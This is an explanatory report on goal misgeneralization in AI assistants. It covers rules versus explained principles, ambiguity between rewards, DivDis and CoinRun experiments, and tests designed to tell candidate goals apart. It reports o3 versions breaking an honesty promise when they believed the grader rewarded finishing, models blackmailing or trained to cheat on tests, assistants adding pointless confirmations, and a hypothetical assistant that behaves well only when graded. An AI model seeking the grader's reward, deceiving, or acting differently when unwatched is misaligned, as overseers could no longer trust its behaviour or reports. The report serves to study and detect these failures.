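Researchers trained models on documents about Anthropic's guidelines and on stories about AI systems that behaved admirably. Training on a large mixture of the two cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The stories could show both what a character did and why. But the researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered, and stories about any AI that was kind and ethical might have worked just as well.

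### Rules and judgment in the developers' documents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that clear rules are more transparent, but generally favors good judgment and a small number of well-understood rules, arguing that these generalize better than unexplained constraints. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about that person, which could affect its behavior in many other situations.

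An assistant could learn the wrong goal from demonstrations in which it asks for confirmation before deleting a temporary file that the user has just told it to delete. The developers would mean to teach it to protect people's data, but pointless confirmations also fit the goal of avoiding blame. An explanation might steer the assistant toward the intended goal, but it would be more convincing if the demonstrations left out confirmations that serve no purpose.

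OpenAI makes a related argument in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026. As models take more consequential actions, the company wants them to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. In the Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI warns against following instructions only literally, which fails in cases nobody anticipated, and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgment with the model's.

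These documents describe aims, not results. When it announced its constitution, Anthropic wrote that explaining its reasons should make training more likely to produce good values, but that Claude might not always live up to them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to teach the Model Spec's values, and that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

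Some outside evidence suggests that Anthropic's approach helps. According to Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026), researchers divided the constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models trained on it broke them much less often than older models. The newer models presumably differed in other ways too, so the constitution may explain only part of the improvement.

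### What a stated reason leaves open

The assistant will find some actions difficult to classify as "hard to undo". A shop may refund a purchase, but only after a week of emails. The sender of a message can delete it, but the recipient may already have read it. Suppose the phrase clearly covers or excludes 90 of the assistant's 100 kinds of action and leaves 10 arguable. That leaves $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible rules, compared with $2^{99}$ after demonstrations of deletions alone, which settle only one kind of action.

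The phrase settles whether most of the 100 kinds of action are in scope, so the developers need examples only for the ten that are still arguable. One demonstration of each would settle those. If the developers instead picked kinds of action at random from all 100, they would need about 290 demonstrations on average to include all ten.

Adding examples to a written rule helps only if they distinguish the intended scope from other plausible readings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have "overdetermined answers", and so don't teach what to do in difficult cases. Such examples don't show which reading of the rule is intended.

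The calculation also assumes that the model understands the phrase and acts on it. Gopher's written instructions didn't stop it from asking "What's 6?" When examples point to a different rule than the words do, a model may follow the examples.

A model can also repeat a principle without following it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing how well their models recalled the constitution with how they behaved. Models that recalled it better also did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test, which suggests they weren't only memorizing. But the comparison is between models trained on different amounts of material, so it doesn't show that a given model will do what it recites. The models also gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

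Developers therefore have to test a stated reason on cases the training examples left out, not just ask the assistant to explain the rule. If the assistant has learned from deletions to ask before hard-to-undo actions, the useful tests are purchases, emails and permission changes, along with harmless actions where it shouldn't ask.

Writing such tests also takes examples. OpenAI uses a model to grade whether responses follow its Spec, with a separate scoring guide for each test prompt. To check a guide, its researchers write responses that people label as following or breaking the Spec, then see whether the guide leads to the same verdicts. When the verdicts differ, the researchers look for a mistake in the guide, the grader or the label.

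### Comparing the two at equal cost

The closest comparisons have mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues found that reasoning helped a good deal when the number of transcripts stayed the same, but their plain demonstrations weren't chosen to rule out particular wrong goals. In the restaurant reviews, removing the misleading correlation from the data worked somewhat better than explaining it. When Si and colleagues tried to get GPT-3 to use a less natural feature, written explanations in the prompt worked better than unambiguous demonstrations.

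None of these experiments put equal effort into explanations and distinguishing examples. Counting transcripts or tokens isn't enough to compare effort, because a carefully written explanation may take more work than several recordings, while an instruction added to every prompt takes almost none.

A direct test with the assistant would train two copies of the same model. One would learn from deletion demonstrations that explain why the assistant asks. The other would learn from unexplained demonstrations of deletions, emails and harmless actions, with just enough demonstrations that both datasets cost the same to make. The researchers would then compare the copies on purchases, permission changes and draft messages, which appear in neither dataset.

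## Which wrong goals survive well-spread examples, and what can be done about them?

Suppose developers train the assistant on deletions, emails, purchases and plenty of harmless actions, label every case correctly, and explain why it asks. A wrong goal can still survive if it leads to the same behavior as the intended goal in all of those cases. Some surviving goals are harmless because they would lead to the same behavior everywhere else too. Others would lead to different behavior only in situations that the developers can't put into training. The hardest of these to remove is "do whatever the grader rewards", where the grader is the person or program that scores the assistant's work.

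### Rewards that behavior can't tell apart

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell pointed out that behavior never uniquely determines which reward someone is pursuing. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every behavior equally good.

There are less trivial cases. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any number attached to a situation $s$, such as how tidy the user's desktop is, and let $\gamma$ be a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Now add a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ whenever the assistant moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. Over a long run the bonuses cancel, because the assistant gains each situation's $\Phi$ on arriving and loses it on leaving:

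$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the starting situation is left, and the assistant can't change that. The same behavior is therefore best with or without the bonus in every environment, so developers needn't care which of the two rewards the assistant has learned.

Changing the environment can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that an observer who can freely redesign what each action leads to needs only a few experiments to recover a reward as fully as behavior allows. An assistant's developers have far less freedom. They can record an email demonstration on a system without warning boxes, but not one in a situation they can't build or judge.

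*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes the resulting problem exact. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of conditions available for training, $U$ the reward that the developers train on, and $\tilde U$ some other reward. Training is ambiguous between the two if they have the same best policies under every available condition $\sigma$:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\qquad\text{for all }\sigma\in\mathcal{S}$$

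Suppose also that under some condition outside $\mathcal{S}$, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. The paper's lemma is that if a training method may produce any agent that performs perfectly on $\mathcal{S}$, then it may produce one that pursues $\tilde U$ outside $\mathcal{S}$.

The lemma depends mostly on the assumption that training doesn't favor any one agent over others that perform equally well. Real training does have biases, as the maze agent's preference for yellow showed, and they could favor the intended goal. So the lemma doesn't give a probability of failure, but it does mean that correct examples and good behavior alone can't guarantee that the agent learned the intended goal. For a guarantee, developers would have to add a situation where the two goals differ, know something about the learner's biases, or examine more than behavior, such as the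 network's internal activity.

### A goal that fits every correctly graded example

Together, the email and font change examples rule out all four rivals in the earlier table, but they don't rule out "do what the grader rewards". If the grader marks both cases correctly, this goal also has the assistant ask before the email and change the font without asking. Any other correctly graded example would fail to rule it out for the same reason.

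Only an example that the grader scores wrongly can distinguish the intended goal from the goal of pursuing the grader's score. If a scoring program mistakenly penalizes the assistant for asking before a bank transfer, pursuing the score earns more than pursuing the intended goal, so training pushes the assistant toward pursuing the score. An adversary that searches for situations with high regret can't help either, because an agent that perfectly pursues the grader's score has no regret by that score.

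*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves two results about how a wrong goal can survive training in an agent that answers questions. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, then every agent that performs perfectly gives the answers the evaluator would accept, not the ones the agent believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, the agent could learn to predict either which code is correct or what the engineer would say. Those predictions differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find, which is also when an honest answer would be most useful.

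### Testing for reward-seeking

It is hard to tell whether language models learn this goal, because a model that pursues it behaves well whenever the grader is right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for it by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set swapped the preferences. If the two copies then behave differently, each in the direction its grader supposedly prefers, the model is *reward-seeking* in that situation.

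The researchers could have described the grader in the prompt instead, but some of the beliefs were implausible, such as leadership insisting on a particular kind of loop in code, and a capable model might not accept them. The model might also recognize that it was being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between a grader and users as a test and sided with the users.

Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

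| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader in both columns, which shows that its dishonesty depended on what it took the grader to want. The documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest, since it broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did in the first column. The early version broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. This drop makes the comparison between the two columns more informative than either figure alone.

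A second experiment used three habits of coding style, such as using double quotes, across 14 coding tests. On average, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the model's behavior changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions of the model had simply become better at learning from documents.

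Training that directly rewards cheating had a larger effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, beliefs about the grader shifted behavior by an average of 33 percentage points. In a version trained to cheat on tests for reward, they shifted it by 86 points.

In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed attempt to reproduce this finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One null result on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model a reward-seeker. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would get, so their rates are weak evidence of how released models behave.

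### Why more variety may not help

Variety gets rid of goals that are too narrow, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that more of it would get rid of reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker would also score well on whatever tasks developers add. *Physics of RL*, a post that models training mathematically, offers the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because a strategy that works in many environments can gain from training in all of them.

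A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose developers can afford 10,000 training tasks, divided equally among $N$ kinds. A habit that is useful for only one kind of task gets $10{,}000/N$ rounds of practice. A strategy that works for every kind also benefits from the other tasks. If half of each lesson carries over to every other kind, the practice it gets for any one kind is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{N}\Big(1+\frac{N-1}{2}\Big).$$

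Increasing the number of kinds of task from 10 to 1,000 only reduces the rounds for the general strategy from 5,500 to about 5,000, but it cuts those for each local habit from 1,000 to 10.

Like reward-seeking, "ask before hard-to-undo actions" is a general strategy. It applies to emails, purchases and databases, so it also benefits from varied examples. Variety weakens habits specific to one setting, which compete with both goals, but it doesn't determine which of the two the model learns. Reward-seeking may have an advantage when training also includes mathematics and games, which always have a grader but never call for asking permission. To match that advantage, the intended goal would have to be about as broad, such as doing what the developers and users intend.

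The more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL* sorts each attempt at a task by whether the system reasons about its grader. In a single environment, such reasoning can win either because it gets better results from the start or because it starts out no better but improves faster. Adding environments strengthens whatever transfers between them. In simulations, reward-seeking that was very rare at first could still take over, given enough environments. The number needed rose roughly as a power of its initial rarity.

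That result depends on assuming that reasoning about the grader improves performance on average, and that this reasoning transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. Readers of the post questioned both the assumptions and the contrast. One suggested that habits tied to a context might be easier to learn, and another pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes well without being reward-seeking.

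The first assumption matters a good deal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how a common reinforcement learning method, which compares several attempts at the same task, strengthens a behavior. If a fraction $q$ of the attempts show the behavior, and their scores are $\bar A$ above average on a standardized scale, the behavior's weight (on a logarithmic scale) changes in each batch by

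$$\Delta\theta=k\,q\,\bar A,$$

where $k$ is a constant that depends on the training setup. When a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal earn the same scores, $\bar A$ is zero and training doesn't favor either. Reward-seeking spreads only where it earns more, because the grader makes mistakes or because thinking about the grader helps to find a good answer. By this formula, correcting a grader's mistakes wouldn't remove reward-seeking, but it would take away one of the things that feeds it. It also helps if the behavior is rare to begin with. One that appears in 0.1% of attempts gets a tenth of the push that it would get at 1%.

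Some evidence supports this way of accounting. The Beam researchers compared predictions with results across 318 training runs and found that a behavior's starting frequency and advantage together predicted its change better than frequency alone did. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) followed three features of a model's internal activity while the model trained on school math problems. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers indicated whether training would strengthen it, although the size and course of the change varied.

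Testing the hypothesis about variety requires comparing more varied training with less, which neither a single set of math problems nor the o3 run does. *Physics of RL* proposes making reward-seeking more or less common in several copies of a model, training the copies on larger and smaller sets of environments, and checking whether reward-seeking can start out rarer and still become dominant with the larger sets. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common, which could make the results of such experiments easier to compare.

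### Learners that keep several goals

When examples fit several goals, ordinary training picks one and gives no sign that others fit too. A learner could instead keep more than one and use new, unlabeled situations to find out where they differ.

DivDis, a method that Lee, Yao and Finn presented in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2023), does this with one network that has several outputs, called heads. Every head has to fit the labeled examples. Training also penalizes the heads for the mutual information between their predictions on unlabeled ones, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. For two heads with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it is

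$$I(y_1;y_2)=\sum_{y_1,y_2}p(y_1,y_2)\log_2\frac{p(y_1,y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}.$$

Suppose that in the assistant's labeled examples, warning boxes appear with exactly the hard-to-undo actions, and one head learns "hard to undo" while another learns "warning box". If the unlabeled recordings include every combination of the two features equally often, the heads' answers are independent and the penalty is zero. If the features always occur together in the unlabeled recordings too, and half the recordings show hard-to-undo actions, the heads always agree and the penalty is 1 bit. The developers therefore still need recordings in which one feature occurs without the other, but they don't have to know in advance which ones they are.

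The penalty works better for goals that cut across each other than for goals nested one inside the other. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 situations involve hard-to-undo actions, and 10 of those 40 are deletions. The rules "ask before deletions" and "ask if hard to undo" disagree in 30 situations, yet they share about 0.14 bits of mutual information. A program that minimizes mutual information would therefore favor pairing the intended rule with an unrelated one, and might never produce the narrow rule that the developers most need to see.

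In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried a similar idea on the game where agents had learned to run past the coin. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and their algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one picture of success for each candidate and chose the coin. The agent then trained briefly on that reward, using its own estimates of when it had earned the reward. The researchers tested this agent and three others on 50,000 new levels.

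| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Keeps both rewards and maximizes their average | 65.4% |
| Uses the reward that the person chose | 71.7% |

The first row is the appropriate baseline because an agent that runs to the right often picks up the coin by accident. Standard training improved on it by less than four percentage points, and a single choice by a person raised the improvement to about 16 points, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and the researchers tried it in only one game. In that game, two candidates were enough, and the correct one happened to be among them.

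The agent that averaged the two rewards needed no human answer, but that approach requires goals that don't conflict, such as collecting the coin and then going right. The assistant can't both ask before sending an email and send it without asking, so averaging would only favor whichever goal had more reward at stake.

Reward-seeking is a harder case for all these methods. A head that predicts the grader's verdict and a head that predicts the right answer give the same output whenever the grader is correct. They could disagree on recordings the grader would misjudge, but then someone has to decide which head is right, and may make the same mistake as the grader.

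### Asking for help

An agent could also ask what its goal requires when it meets something unfamiliar, which is different from asking a user to confirm an action. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh et al., 2024) tested this in CoinRun, comparing several ways of deciding when the agent should ask a supervisor for help. Help consistently improved performance, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state tended to request it only after the agent had already gone wrong. That state didn't seem to represent the coin at all, so a coin in a strange place gave the agent no reason to be unsure.

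The same would be true of an assistant that had learned to respond to warning boxes. It would treat an email without a box as an easy case in which it should go ahead.

An assistant that kept track of several possible goals could ask the developers when those goals call for different actions. After one deletion example, the Bayesian learner was unsure about force-pushing code but nearly certain that it could open a file without asking. It should ask the developers about force-pushing, because either answer would change its beliefs. After ten deletion examples, it would be almost certain that only deletions matter and wouldn't ask about force-pushing. Asking therefore works only if the learner's confidence is justified, and near-identical examples can make it overconfident.

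Anthropic's study of permission prompts suggests that frequent questions also tire the people who answer them. Collecting these questions during training would be better, because a developer can then consider each one carefully and turn the answer into a new demonstration.

### Tests in which each goal gives a different answer

Whatever method developers use, they need to find out which goal the assistant ended up with. On a large test that resembles the training data, an assistant with any of the surviving goals would get a perfect score. A small test can distinguish the goals if each one would lead to a different pattern of answers. The three situations below are enough to tell five goals apart. In the last one, the developers have first used invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to convince the assistant that its grader penalizes questions.

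| Goal | Place an order; no box | Change a file's extension; warning box | Force-push to a shared branch; no box; grader "penalizes questions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask if hard to undo (intended) | ask | go ahead | ask |
| Ask before deletions and outgoing messages | go ahead | go ahead | go ahead |
| Ask before everything | ask | ask | ask |
| Ask if a warning box appears | go ahead | ask | go ahead |
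| Do what the grader rewards | ask | go ahead | go ahead |

Two situations with two possible answers each could separate at most four goals. Three situations allow eight patterns of answers, including three that none of the listed goals predicts. If the assistant keeps producing one of those three, it has probably learned something that isn't on the list, or a mixture of goals.

Developers should test many versions of each situation, because a single answer may be an accident. They should also test a second copy of the model that has read documents saying the opposite about its grader. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the first copy stopped asking questions because of what the grader supposedly wants or because the documents made questions seem unwelcome in general.

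A wrong goal that nobody listed can still give the same answers as the intended one. For example, "Ask before deletions and anything that costs money or affects other people" gives the right answer in all three situations. An assistant with this goal would permanently compress the user's own photos without asking, but someone has to think of testing that case.

Random testing can rule out some wrong goals that developers haven't thought of. If the assistant behaves correctly in 300 situations drawn at random from a broad pool, developers can rule out, with about 95% confidence, any goal that would make it go wrong in more than 1% of that pool. An assistant with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$). The result applies only to situations like those in the pool, and only if the people checking the answers can recognize a mistake.

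Developers also have to keep the test cases out of training. If they retrain the assistant on the cases it fails, passing those cases no longer shows how far the goal extends.

Random tests are weakest against reward-seeking, because somebody grades every one. An assistant that asks before risky actions only when it expects a grader to check could pass all 300 tests and then wipe a disk on a machine it believes nobody is watching. The altered beliefs in the third situation avoid this problem, as long as the assistant accepts the documents and doesn't recognize the situation as a test.
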